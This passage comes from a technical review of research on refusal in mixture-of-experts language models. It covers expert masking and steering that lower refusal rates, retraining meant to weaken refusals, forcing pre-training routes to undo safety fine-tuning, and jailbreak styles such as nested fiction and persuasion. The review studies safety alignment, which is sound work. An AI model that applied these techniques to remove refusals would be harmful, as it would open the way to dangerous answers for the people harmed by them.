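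The other measure is the overlap of chosen experts between two texts. For each text, the researchers add up the routing weights over all the tokens studied and list the eight experts with the most weight in each layer. They then count how many experts the two texts' lists share in each layer. A score of 8 means the lists are identical. Two random lists would share 2 experts on average in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 per layer, and 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128.

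### A refusal and an answer to the same request

For each harmful request, Zhang and colleagues prepared a refusal and a compliant reply. They fed each reply to the model as if it had written the reply itself, a technique called teacher forcing, and recorded the routing for the reply's tokens. As a control, they compared the routing for refusals of different harmful requests.

| Model | Divergence, refusal and answer to the same request | Divergence, refusals of different requests | Shared experts out of 8, refusal and answer to the same request | Shared experts out of 8, refusals of different requests |
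|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

In all three models, changing the request altered the routing more than switching from refusal to compliance did. The divergence was about 6 times as large in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 26 times as large in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is surprising because refusals to different requests often share their wording. If the router had a separate set of experts for writing refusals, two refusals should have followed more similar routes than a refusal and an answer to the same request.

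The overlap figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are less clear-cut. A refusal and an answer to the same request share 7.18 of the top eight experts, while refusals of different requests share 6.71, a gap of less than half an expert per layer. The 0.82 experts per layer that differ between a refusal and an answer also add up to about 39 across the model's 48 layers, which could be enough to affect whether it refuses. Lai and colleagues removed almost a quarter of this model's refusals by masking only 12 experts. But in gpt-oss-20b, a refusal and an answer to the same request differ by only about 2 experts across all 24 layers.

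The experiment is good evidence that writing a refusal doesn't need special experts, but it provides little evidence about whether the router helped to trigger the refusal, because it compares only what happens after the model has read the request. A language model reads from left to right, so its routing for the request's tokens is the same whichever reply follows. Any routing choice that makes the model more likely to refuse could happen during those tokens.

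### Forced refusals and harmless twins

The other two experiments do look at the routing of the request. In one, Zhang and colleagues took harmless coding and translation tasks and added a fixed opening that makes the model refuse. This changed the routing very little. The divergence from the original request was 0.0098 for coding and 0.0346 for translation, with overlaps of 7.04 and 7.68. Coding and translation requests with the same opening differed much more from each other, with a divergence of 0.3379 and an overlap of 2.93.

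Coding and translation differ in much more than subject, since one contains programming syntax and the other contains text in several languages. The control is therefore such a large change that almost any other would look small beside it. A refusal that results from an instruction may also work differently from one the model learned in safety training.

For the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote harmless versions of harmful requests, keeping the subject and sentence structure but removing the harmful intent. The routing divergence between the two versions was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 between random harmful requests and 0.2282 between random harmless ones. Changing only the intent therefore altered the routing more than 40 per cent as much as changing the whole request did, a far larger share than in the other experiments.

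This is the most direct test of whether the router responds to harm, but it has the least data, since the paper lists only seven pairs. Some pairs differ by a word or two, while others replace much of the sentence, so part of the divergence may come from the new words rather than the new intent. The result is consistent with a router that responds mostly to subject and partly to harm, so it doesn't show that the router ignores harm.

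Averaging over tokens could also hide a brief but important change. If the routing of a 30-token request diverged by 0.3 at each of its last two tokens and not at all before then, the average would be 0.02, which falls between the two small values from the forced refusals. A change would matter most at the last few tokens, because the model is about to start its reply.

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures from the same three experiments, but the two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication.

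### Does the router respond to topic?

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the router sends requests to topic specialists. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a more cautious explanation. Because the router only multiplies the representation by a matrix, two tokens with similar representations must get similar scores. If P is the router's matrix and h and h′ are two representations, then

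‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h − h′‖

The distance between two sets of router scores is at most the distance between the representations, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch any difference. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound and check it on five models. In those models, representations that were close together had similar scores, while those far apart could have either similar or different scores.

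A harmful request and its twin share most of their words, so their representations are probably similar. The router would then send them to similar experts even if no expert specialises in the subject. Wang and colleagues' own results make topic specialists hard to identify. When different models worked on the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than for entirely different questions. In deeper layers, a model sometimes used almost the same experts to read texts on unrelated subjects.

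How the model routed a prompt also didn't predict how it routed the reply. Experts it hardly used for the prompt could still matter when it generated the reply. A study that records routing only for the prompt might therefore miss experts that help produce the refusal, and one that records it only for the reply might miss experts that respond to the prompt's harmful content.

### What happens when the answers have to be good?

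If refusals depended on a separate route, blocking that route should make the model answer harmful requests about as competently as harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the interventions from the previous section, SteerMoE and SAFEX's masking, on five models and measured the results with their three grades of attack success rate (ASR). They also gave each model 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

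| Model state, average of five | Harmful | Harmful and coherent | Harmful, coherent, relevant and specific | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.1% | not reported | not reported | 69.9% |
| SteerMoE | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% | 59.0% |
| SAFEX masking | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 45.4% |

Only about a quarter of the apparent successes met the strictest standard. General ability also fell sharply, by 10.9 points on MMLU with SteerMoE and 24.5 with SAFEX masking. Masking lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score from 58.3 to 30.8 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Much of the fall in refusals under masking may therefore come from damage to the model, which would make it weak evidence of how an intact model decides to refuse.

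But some of the effect remains under strict grading. The unchanged models' strict ASR can't be higher than their loose one, so it is at most 3.1 per cent. SteerMoE raised it to 12.9 per cent, at least four times as high, so changing which experts are available does sometimes produce a competent harmful answer. The effect of SAFEX masking is much smaller, with a strict ASR of 6.6 per cent.

The strict grading has some support from 150 replies that three of the authors labelled by hand. Compared with their majority verdict, a test for harm and coherence alone wrongly counted 34 replies as successes. Adding the quality grade reduced this to 7 and raised overall agreement from 76.7 to 94.7 per cent. The sample is small, though, and the labellers had also designed the measure.

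Zhang and colleagues also compared the rival methods with their own, RASET, which weakens refusals by retraining a few experts while leaving the router's weights unchanged. RASET did better on both answer quality and MMLU, but they ran the rival methods with default settings, and other settings might have done less damage. SAFEX was designed to study refusals rather than to produce useful answers, so a low usefulness score doesn't mean it failed at its purpose.

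The retrained models also provide evidence about the router's role, but they support the paper's account less well than it suggests. The paper describes the routing as largely preserved after retraining. On harmful requests, however, the models before and after retraining shared only 5.66 of their top eight experts per layer, compared with 7.03 on coding and 7.10 on translation. That overlap is within the range of 5.34 to 6.71 for refusals of entirely different requests in the teacher-forcing experiment. The divergence, at 0.0811, was smaller than in the controls for two of the three models.

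These figures come from different kinds of text, so the comparison is rough. The router's weights never changed, so the routes must have changed because the representations reaching the router did. But routing changed most on the requests that the model stopped refusing, so the experiment can't rule out that rerouting contributed to the loss of refusals.

### Does the refusal signal follow the routing?

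Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) asked whether an expert's routing statistics predict how much its output affects refusals. Their paper, *Expert-Aware Refusal Steering*, is an earlier version of the steering study described in the previous section and uses the same three models and three system-prompt settings. For each expert, they measured how much more often the router made it the top choice on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They compared this with how likely the model was to begin a refusal after steering with that expert's direction.

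The two were only weakly related. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 for no relationship, ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine combinations of model and prompt. The expert whose direction was most similar to the whole layer's refusal direction was never one that stood out in the routing record.

Even so, routing-selected experts in gpt-oss-20b had an advantage over random ones in all three settings, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.02). Marbut and colleagues tested a compressed copy of the model and made it answer without its usual reasoning, so the result may not hold for the model in ordinary use.

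In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b was also the model whose refusals and answers to the same request shared the most experts. This is compatible with Marbut and colleagues' finding. They recorded the last five tokens of the prompt, where the router may respond to harm, while Zhang and colleagues recorded the reply, when the same experts may be able to produce either a refusal or an answer.

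If the refusal signal doesn't follow the routing, it may come from attention. Marbut and colleagues inferred this from the gap between steering a whole layer and steering with one of its experts, which grew when they added safety instructions. In gpt-oss-20b, the longer safety prompt cut the attack success rate of single-expert steering from 65 to 13 per cent, but that of whole-layer steering only from 94 to 83 per cent.

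Attention is a plausible explanation because it carries information from a system prompt to later tokens. But the whole-layer representation also contains what experts in earlier layers have added, so the missing signal could come from those experts. The steering results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) is a study by the company Continuum AI of an MoE model with 320 billion parameters. It finds that attention, dense layers and experts produce refusals jointly, and that most of the effect cannot be attributed to any one of them alone.

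### Can an expert matter for refusal without the router choosing it for that?

Masking experts weakens refusals, yet routing is similar whether the model refuses or answers. Both can be true if the router doesn't select experts specifically for refusals, but some of the experts it selects also contribute to them.

In the invented example, the router sends every chemistry question to expert A, which pushes the model towards refusing the dangerous ones. Masking A sends all of these questions to B. If B learned to respond to harm only in its own subjects, the model stops refusing dangerous chemistry questions, but it answers them badly because B knows little chemistry. Nobody could tell from the original routing record that A affected safety. The experiments found a similar pattern, though damage from the masking could also produce it.

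*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* provides a small piece of evidence for this. The study compared routing on 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts and found that Mixtral used most experts about equally on both. On average, it took 154 of the model's 256 experts to account for 80 per cent of the routing on a harmful prompt, and 151 on a harmless one. Suppressing the five experts most skewed towards harmless prompts reduced refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful prompts. That drop would be surprising if refusals came from experts that the router reserves for harmful requests.

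Another method chose the five experts by how strongly the router's weights affected the model's predictions, and refusals fell from 34 to 22. But the unchanged model refused 24 times in one run and 34 in the other, a gap about as large as the effect. The study also didn't test five random experts as a control, so it can't show that these particular experts mattered.

If the subject-matter hypothesis is right, masking the experts most active on one subject should weaken refusals mainly on that subject, and should also make the model worse at answering harmless questions about it. If the router instead sends all harmful requests to a common set of experts that produce refusals, masking those experts should weaken refusals on every subject and do little other damage. This would be fairly easy to check by measuring refusal rates for each subject, since an overall rate can't distinguish the two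 outcomes.

Such a test might not give the same answer for every model. Marbut and colleagues found a few experts in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE that the router chose much more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, or the reverse. The pattern was less clear in Mixtral. These experts gave better steering directions than random ones only in gpt-oss-20b. Training could also matter. Liang and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning can make a model appear safer by changing its routing while leaving unsafe experts uncorrected. After such training, the router could play a large part in refusals even if it played none before.

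A more direct experiment would run the model on a harmful request using the routing recorded for a matching harmless request, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the model still refused, its refusal would not depend on the router treating the two requests differently. If it gave a competent answer, the difference in routing would be part of the cause of the refusal, even if that difference looked small on average.

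## Does safety fine-tuning reach every expert?

The route a request takes matters for safety only if experts on different routes behave differently. Safety training may create such differences, because it changes an expert's weights mainly through the tokens the router sends to that expert. If the harmful requests in the training data keep going to the same experts, the others might keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and an unusual harmful request that reaches them might get an answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a structural weakness of MoE models in *MESA*, because an attacker could try to steer requests towards the unaligned experts.

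### What a single training example can change

During training, a loss L measures how far the model's output is from the reply that the developer wants, and the gradient of L gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. In the formula for an MoE layer, y = x + Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), the weights θᵢ of expert i affect the output only through the term gᵢ · Eᵢ(x). By the chain rule, one token's gradient for those weights is

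∂L/∂θᵢ = gᵢ · (∂Eᵢ(x)/∂θᵢ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂y if the router selects expert i, and 0 if it does not

A token can't train an expert that the router leaves out, because the weighted sum of expert outputs has no term for that expert. For the experts that the router selects, the gradient is proportional to gᵢ, the weight on the expert's output. If expert A has a weight of 0.73 and expert B has 0.27, A's gradient is 2.7 times as large as B's, other things being equal.

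The same reasoning applies inside an expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write each neuron's contribution as the product of the expert's routing weight, the neuron's activation and the neuron's output weights. The gradient for those output weights is therefore proportional to the routing weight times the activation. If a neuron's activation is near zero on a token, training on that token barely changes the neuron's output weights, even if the router selects its expert.

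An expert can still change at a step where it receives no tokens. Most developers train with Adam or a variant of it, an optimiser that moves each weight according to running averages of its past gradients. An expert therefore keeps moving after its last gradient, although with Adam's usual settings the momentum falls below 1 per cent of its starting value after 44 steps. Adam also divides each update by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients, so a few tokens can change a rarely used expert disproportionately. A weight whose only gradient arrives halfway through a 500-step run moves about as far as a weight with a steady gradient moves in 15 steps.

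Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step. A decay of 0.1 would shrink them by only about 0.1 per cent in total over the 500 steps, and at the learning rate, that Sun and colleagues used for ordinary fine-tuning, and this shrinkage is unrelated to refusal.

A load-balancing loss trains a neglected expert only indirectly, by adjusting the router's weights. It can raise the expert's score until the router selects it, and the expert then learns from the tokens it receives. But a balanced load doesn't guarantee that any of those tokens come from harmful requests.

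Shared experts don't have this problem, because they get a gradient from every token. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi K2, Llama 4, the DeepSeek series from V2 to V4 and one version of Gemma 4 as recent models with shared experts. In four models, Meng and colleagues found that the density of neurons that matter for safety was between 0.63 and 0.89 times as high in shared experts as in routed experts. Training an expert on every token of safety data evidently doesn't make it the main place where a model stores its safety training.

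An expert's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Safety training changes attention and earlier layers, so the expert receives a different input and produces a different output. Later layers may also learn to use that output differently. Unchanged weights therefore don't prove that the model handles the expert's tokens as it did before safety training.

### The arithmetic of coverage

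Suppose the router selects a given expert for each token in the safety data with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it never selects that expert in N tokens is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small.

| Activation frequency on safety data | Expected selections in 1 million tokens | Chance of no selection in 1 million tokens | Chance of no selection in 10 million tokens |
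|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A million tokens is a realistic amount for a research experiment. Sun and colleagues took 15,000 safety examples from an existing dataset and cut each off at 1,024 tokens, for a total of at most 15.4 million tokens. If the average example has 100 tokens, the total is 1.5 million. Repeating the examples during training adds little coverage, because the router sends a repeated token to mostly the same experts each time.

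The frequencies in the table are far below average. The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is active for 6.25 per cent of tokens, or 62,500 in a million. The share is smaller in newer designs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives about 2.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 10 of its 512 routed experts and one shared expert. Even there, an expert with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would be about 2,000 times less active than average. If selections were independent, safety training would miss very few experts entirely.

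However, an expert selected at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would process about ten of the million tokens, and some of those might be punctuation or part of a harmless sentence. Ten tokens are enough for the expert to count as covered under the formula, but they are unlikely to teach it much about refusing.

### Why coverage is patchier than the formula suggests

A document usually has one subject and one language. If an expert specialises in a subject or a language, the router will select it for many tokens in a few documents and for hardly any in the rest.

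Suppose an expert processes 10 per cent of tokens in a certain language and none in others, and one document in 10,000 is in that language. Its average frequency is 1 in 100,000, as in the table's top row. If a million tokens consist of 5,000 documents of 200 tokens each, the chance that none of the documents is in the language is 0.9999^5,000, or 0.61, compared with 0.00005 if selections were independent. The expected number of selections is still ten, but almost all of them would come from one or two documents, which the sample may not contain. If the developer collected no safety data in that language, adding more examples in other languages would not help.

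Routers separate languages to some extent. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares how models route parallel texts and finds language-specific routes in the early and late layers, but similar routes across languages in the middle layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds the same pattern across layers, and also finds that routes follow language families.

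For each language and layer of Sarvam-30B, a multilingual MoE model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) lists the ten experts whose use correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with whether a prompt is harmful. At layer 11, English shares 5 to 7 of its ten experts with each Indian language tested. At layer 18, it shares 0 to 2, about as many as expected by chance. The overlap rises and falls similarly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training on English refusals may therefore reach the middle-layer experts that matter in other languages but miss many of those near the output. The middle-layer overlap could still be enough for the model to refuse, but these correlations alone can't show whether it is.

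The neurons a model relies on also vary with subject matter. Zhou and colleagues ran six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text, and identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most in each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Format also mattered, because multiple-choice questions and free-form answers on the same kind of material shared about 35 per cent on average. Counting the tokens that reach an expert can therefore overstate how well safety training covers it, since chat-style refusals might train one set of neurons while medical questions depend on another.

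Safety data may also use a narrower set of experts than other data. Sun and colleagues found that both safety-related and general requests used a few experts heavily, but general requests used a broad range of experts while safety requests relied on a small subset. In their conference slides for *MESA*, they describe the routing of safety data as "more rigid and uneven" than that of general data.

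The gradient argument would need this narrow routing to matter in practice, but the routing may simply reflect the narrow range of subjects in the safety data. A safety dataset contains many similar requests, while a general instruction dataset includes mathematics, code and translation. A thousand cookery questions might also use a narrow set of experts. Comparing safety requests with harmless requests on an equally narrow range of subjects would show whether the pattern is related to harm. The small study of Mixtral described earlier found that harmful and harmless prompts used almost equally broad sets of experts.

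### Three different ways to miss an expert

The statement that safety training "does not reach" an expert can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

The router may never select an expert while the model is learning to refuse, leaving that expert untouched. Its weights would stay almost the same, apart from weight decay and changes caused by other data. The coverage arithmetic applies only to this case.

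Safety fine-tuning may instead bypass an expert. The router selected the expert for harmful requests at first, but training reduced the loss by sending those requests elsewhere, so the expert's own weights probably changed little. Anything that sent the requests back to it would weaken the refusals. A bypassed expert could still be one of the most heavily used in the model because of the other requests it handles.

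Safety fine-tuning may also change an expert's weights but train it too narrowly. The expert then helps the model refuse requests like those in the training data, but not requests in another language, format or style. Dense models can have this problem too, since any network may fail to generalise from its training examples. It could be worse in an MoE model if separate experts or neurons handle the unfamiliar requests.

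These possibilities need different remedies. More varied safety data would help with untouched and narrowly trained experts, but it might do little for bypassed ones, because the router could learn to send the new examples elsewhere too.

### Forcing the old routes back

Liang and colleagues tested for bypassing in OLMoE. They fine-tuned all the model's weights for safety, then gave it harmful requests rewritten with three kinds of jailbreak. They made the fine-tuned model read each prompt using the experts that the original model had selected in every layer when reading the same prompt, then let it write its reply with its own routing. The table gives the harmlessness rate, the share of replies that a language model judged harmless.

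| Kind of jailbreak | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with the original routes | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 27% |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 41% |

Forcing the old routes back removed between half and three quarters of the improvement. For disguised text, 27 per cent of the improvement survived, calculated as (0.61 − 0.47) / (0.99 − 0.47). Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut because training lowered the loss partly by rerouting the prompts, while the experts on the old routes remained unsafe. They also report that harmlessness fell by about 0.4 in the same test on Mixtral.

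The result is the best evidence so far that the router can store part of what a model learns in safety training. Damage from the unfamiliar routes is a less likely explanation here than in the masking experiments. Garbled text would probably be scored as harmless, so damage should have raised the rate of harmless responses, but the rate fell.

But the test could give this result even if the experts on the old routes had changed a great deal. Full fine-tuning changes the router and the experts together, so an expert may learn to support refusals on the tokens it now receives, and sending it other tokens could weaken them. Liang and colleagues attribute the part of the gain that survived to some repair of the experts, but full fine-tuning also changed attention, which could have produced that part by itself.

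Liang and colleagues ran the same test on a model trained with their method, RASA. RASA retrains selected experts with the routing fixed, then adjusts the router separately. The model's harmlessness score fell by only 0.04 to 0.06, to between 0.94 and 0.96. They conclude that a model still refuses harmful requests after its routing changes if training has repaired the experts themselves.

The RASA model is an imperfect control because its routing had barely moved. The researchers measured how far each model's routing had shifted from the original on the same jailbreak prompts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The values were 0.033, 0.054 and 0.022 after full fine-tuning, and 0.006, 0.006 and 0.004 after RASA. Restoring the original routes was therefore a much smaller change for the RASA model, and would probably do less harm whether or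 not its experts were better trained.

A fairer comparison would force both models onto routes that differ from their own by the same amount. Another useful control would use routes from a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same data in a different order. If those routes also weakened refusals, the loss would come from the mismatch between routes and experts, not from the return to old, unsafe routes.

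Liang and colleagues also measured how often the models selected the experts that successful jailbreaks activate disproportionately. RASA reduced this by about 5 to 7 per cent, and full fine-tuning by 15 to 18 per cent. The reduction from full fine-tuning seems too small to account for most of the improvement it produced. The rest might come from which other experts replaced them, or from rerouting at a few decisive tokens, which an average over all tokens would hide.

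The fine-tuning in this experiment was also cruder than a developer's would be. Full fine-tuning made Qwen3-30B-A3B refuse between 50 and 97 per cent of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, up from 5 per cent. A model can learn to refuse nearly everything without learning to recognise harm, and such indiscriminate refusal may be easier to learn through routing than the more selective refusal of a released model.

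### How much can the router learn by itself?

The restoration test ran the fine-tuned weights on the original model's routes. The opposite test, with the original weights on the fine-tuned model's routes, would also help. If the original experts produced mostly harmless replies on those routes, rerouting alone would be enough to explain much of the improvement.

A comparison by Sun and colleagues comes close to this. For each of two models, they fine-tuned only the router in one copy and only the experts in another. They then scored both copies on two sets of jailbreaks by the percentage of replies judged safe.

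| Model and test set | Original model | Only the router trained | Only the experts trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WildJailbreak | 43.4 | 60.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Strata | 70.5 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, WildJailbreak | 75.3 | 84.4 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Strata | 88.0 | 78.0 | 98.5 |

In three of the four cases, training the router alone gave 42 to 69 per cent of the safety improvement that training the experts alone gave. In the fourth, it made the model less safe. Training only the router can therefore provide a useful part of the improvement, but not reliably.

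The comparison makes expert training look better than it is, because that training also severely damaged the models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 56.0 to 8.3 per cent when only the experts changed, and to 52.9 per cent when only the router did. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell from 96.7 to 31.2 per cent when only the experts changed, and to 82.0 per cent when only the router did. A model that has lost most of its ability in mathematics may also have lost some of its ability to give harmful answers.

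Researchers can design a model whose router supplies nearly all of its safety. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a model whose experts learned harmful knowledge while its router learned to combine them into safe, informative replies. Without the router, the individual experts had a mean safety score of 2.8 per cent. Because this extreme case of bypassing was deliberate, it doesn't show what ordinary safety training tends to produce.

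Ordinary fine-tuning often changes the routing. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that standard supervised fine-tuning shifts routing considerably from the base model's, and concludes that models adapt partly by sending tokens to different experts. *DBES* (2026) finds clear differences in expert use between the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of the same Qwen3 model, which were post-trained differently.

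Other comparisons show little change in expert use. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's overall pattern of expert use stayed about the same through fine-tuning. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) lists the five most active experts on several kinds of instruction in the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and the lists are largely the same. But bypassing can occur even when the most active experts stay the same. In the restoration test, undoing a small average shift in routing was enough to remove at least half of the improvement.

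### Experts that learned only one kind of refusal

Liang and colleagues also provide good evidence for narrow training. They used RASA to train separate copies of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on each of three kinds of jailbreak, then tested each copy on all three.

| Model and training data | Disguised text | Nested fiction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| OLMoE, trained on disguised text | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
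| OLMoE, trained on persuasion | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on persuasion | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Each copy became almost perfectly harmless on the kind of jailbreak it was trained on, but was often no better on the others. However, the OLMoE copy trained on persuasion also improved somewhat on nested fiction.

The untrained experts don't fully explain this. In OLMoE, the sets of experts that RASA selected for two kinds of jailbreak had a Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.31 to 0.38. For sets of equal size, this means about half the experts in one were also in the other. Training on disguised text therefore changed about half of the experts selected for nested fiction, but harmlessness on nested fiction rose only from 0.10 to 0.18. An expert can receive plenty of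 safety training and still contribute little to refusing a request in an unfamiliar form.

The neuron results may explain this. If different formats and domains use different neurons within the same expert, refusal training could change some of those neurons and leave others mostly unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did not study jailbreaks, so this link is only a hypothesis. A dense model trained on one kind of jailbreak might also fail on the others, but Liang and colleagues did not test one for comparison.

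### Has anyone measured how much each expert changed?

The obvious way to find experts that safety training left unchanged is to subtract the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's, one expert at a time. No one appears to have published this measurement. Two studies come close, but neither can show whether safety training missed particular experts.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' weights before and after reinforcement learning and reports that between 68.5 and 96 per cent did not change, depending on the model. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an MoE model, was 86 per cent after more than 8,000 training steps. This figure covers the whole model, so it does not show how the changes were spread across experts. The 14 per cent that changed could be a seventh of the weights in every expert, or all the weights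 in a seventh of the experts. The training was also meant to improve reasoning, not refusals.

Zhou and colleagues ranked individual experts and neurons by importance before and after each training stage and calculated the correlation between the earlier and later rankings. They did not compare weights. A neuron's importance is the overall size of its contribution across many tokens.

| Change from base model to supervised fine-tuning | Correlation for neurons | Correlation for experts |
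|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Instella | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The correlations for the stages after supervised fine-tuning were all above 0.997, so preference optimisation left the rankings of which parts of the model contributed most almost unchanged.

The experts may have learned something even though the rankings stayed stable. The importance measure uses the size of a neuron's output weights but ignores their direction. Suppose a neuron responds to dangerous chemistry and pushes the model towards a detailed answer. If training reversed the direction of its output weights without changing their size, the neuron would push against that answer, but its importance score would stay the same. Rankings can also stay stable when changes are small or spread evenly across many neurons. Because the rankings come from text in broad domains, they don't show what happened on harmful requests.

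Tests on unusual languages and subjects have a similar gap. The multilingual studies show that routing differs between languages, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggests that almost entirely separate sets of experts may explain why safety could fail in only one language. No study appears to have measured how much safety training each expert received, found harmful requests that naturally use the experts that received the least, and checked whether the model answers those requests more often.

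### Would more training of little-used experts help?

Developers could address uneven coverage by making the router send safety data to the neglected experts, but this can weaken the model's general abilities. Sun and colleagues tried fine-tuning different groups of experts. Training the experts that safety requests rarely used forced the router to redirect those requests, and the loss in general abilities outweighed the safety gains. Training the experts that general requests rarely used also did serious damage.

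They offer two theoretical reasons. The first is that the router's weights must change more to raise the use of an expert with a low selection probability p. The minimum change grows in proportion to 1/√p, so it is √6,250, or about 79, times as large for an expert with a probability of 1 in 100,000 as for one with a probability of 6.25 per cent. However, this bound applies to changes in the router's probabilities, while selection depends on rank. An expert just below the cut-off could start receiving tokens after a very small change in its score.

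The other reason is that little-used experts may be fragile. Sun and colleagues bound the expected damage from changing an expert by a risk factor R = p · Λ, where Λ measures how sharply the loss rises when the expert's weights change. They assume Λ grows like p^(−γ) with γ greater than 1, so R grows without limit as p approaches zero. The conclusion depends on that assumption, because if γ were less than 1, R would shrink towards zero and little-used experts would be the safest to change.

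The fragility argument also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that removing little-used experts barely affected refusals. Both could be true, since removing an expert leaves the others unchanged, while training it on redirected tokens can change the routing of much other text. But if the model rarely needs these experts for harmful requests, leaving them untrained may matter little except on unusual inputs.

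### A direct test for unaligned experts

An open model such as OLMoE would suit a direct test because its base weights and training stages are public. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same general instructions and add refusal examples to only one. For every expert, they would record how many safety tokens it received and with what routing weights, separately for each language and subject.

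Comparing the two copies would separate the effect of the refusal examples from the effect of ordinary instruction data. The simplest measure is the distance between an expert's weights in the two copies, divided by the size of the weights. A third copy, trained without refusal examples but with the general data in a different order, would show how much difference to expect by chance.

Researchers should also compare the experts' outputs before and after fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable method, which measures the change at all 6,144 expert positions in Qwen3. It feeds each expert 768 artificial inputs directly, so it can test even experts that the router almost never selects. Adding real representations from harmful requests would show whether the change matters for refusals, since artificial inputs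 may not resemble anything the expert normally receives.

These measurements could identify experts that fine-tuning didn't change, but not show that they are dangerous. A token passes through several experts in every layer, so well-trained ones may outweigh a few untrained ones. Attention may also have already produced a refusal signal that an untrained expert leaves intact. But the masking experiments in *SAFEX* suggest that a few experts can matter, so a small number of untrained ones might still be harmful.

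The behavioural test would therefore use requests that reach the low-coverage experts under normal routing. Researchers could look for these in languages and subjects that the refusal examples left out. Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart in the same language and on the same subject, to check that the model understands the subject and can answer competently. If the fear is correct, the model should answer harmful requests more often when a larger share of the experts handling them are low-coverage, even among requests in the same language.

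That would still be a correlation, because unusual requests might be harder to refuse for other reasons. To test the cause, researchers could retrain only the low-coverage experts on a small set of refusals in the omitted language, while freezing the router and the rest of the model. For comparison, they would give the same training to an equal number of well-covered experts that are just as active on that language. If refusals returned only when the low-coverage experts were retrained, the gap would come from the experts that safety training had missed.

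The comparison also needs a dense model trained on the same examples. If the dense model answered harmful requests in the omitted language about as often as the MoE model did, the problem would be a lack of varied safety data, which affects both designs. If the MoE model answered them much more often, uneven training of its experts would be a likely reason.

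## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to jailbreak by prompt than dense ones?

Jailbreak prompts work on dense models too, so they reveal a weakness of the MoE design only if they work better on MoE models. *SAFEX* reports that they do. Lai and colleagues gave plain harmful requests and jailbreak versions of them to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, and Qwen3-32B, a dense model of about the same total size. The MoE model refused 93.6 per cent of the plain requests and the dense model refused 92.6 per cent. On the jailbreak versions, the refusal rate fell to 45.2 per cent for the MoE model and 64.8 per cent for the dense one. The paper attributes the gap to a fragility "inherent" in MoE architectures.

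A gap of 20.6 points is large, but it comes from a single pair of models that differ in several ways besides their architecture.

### What else differs between the two models

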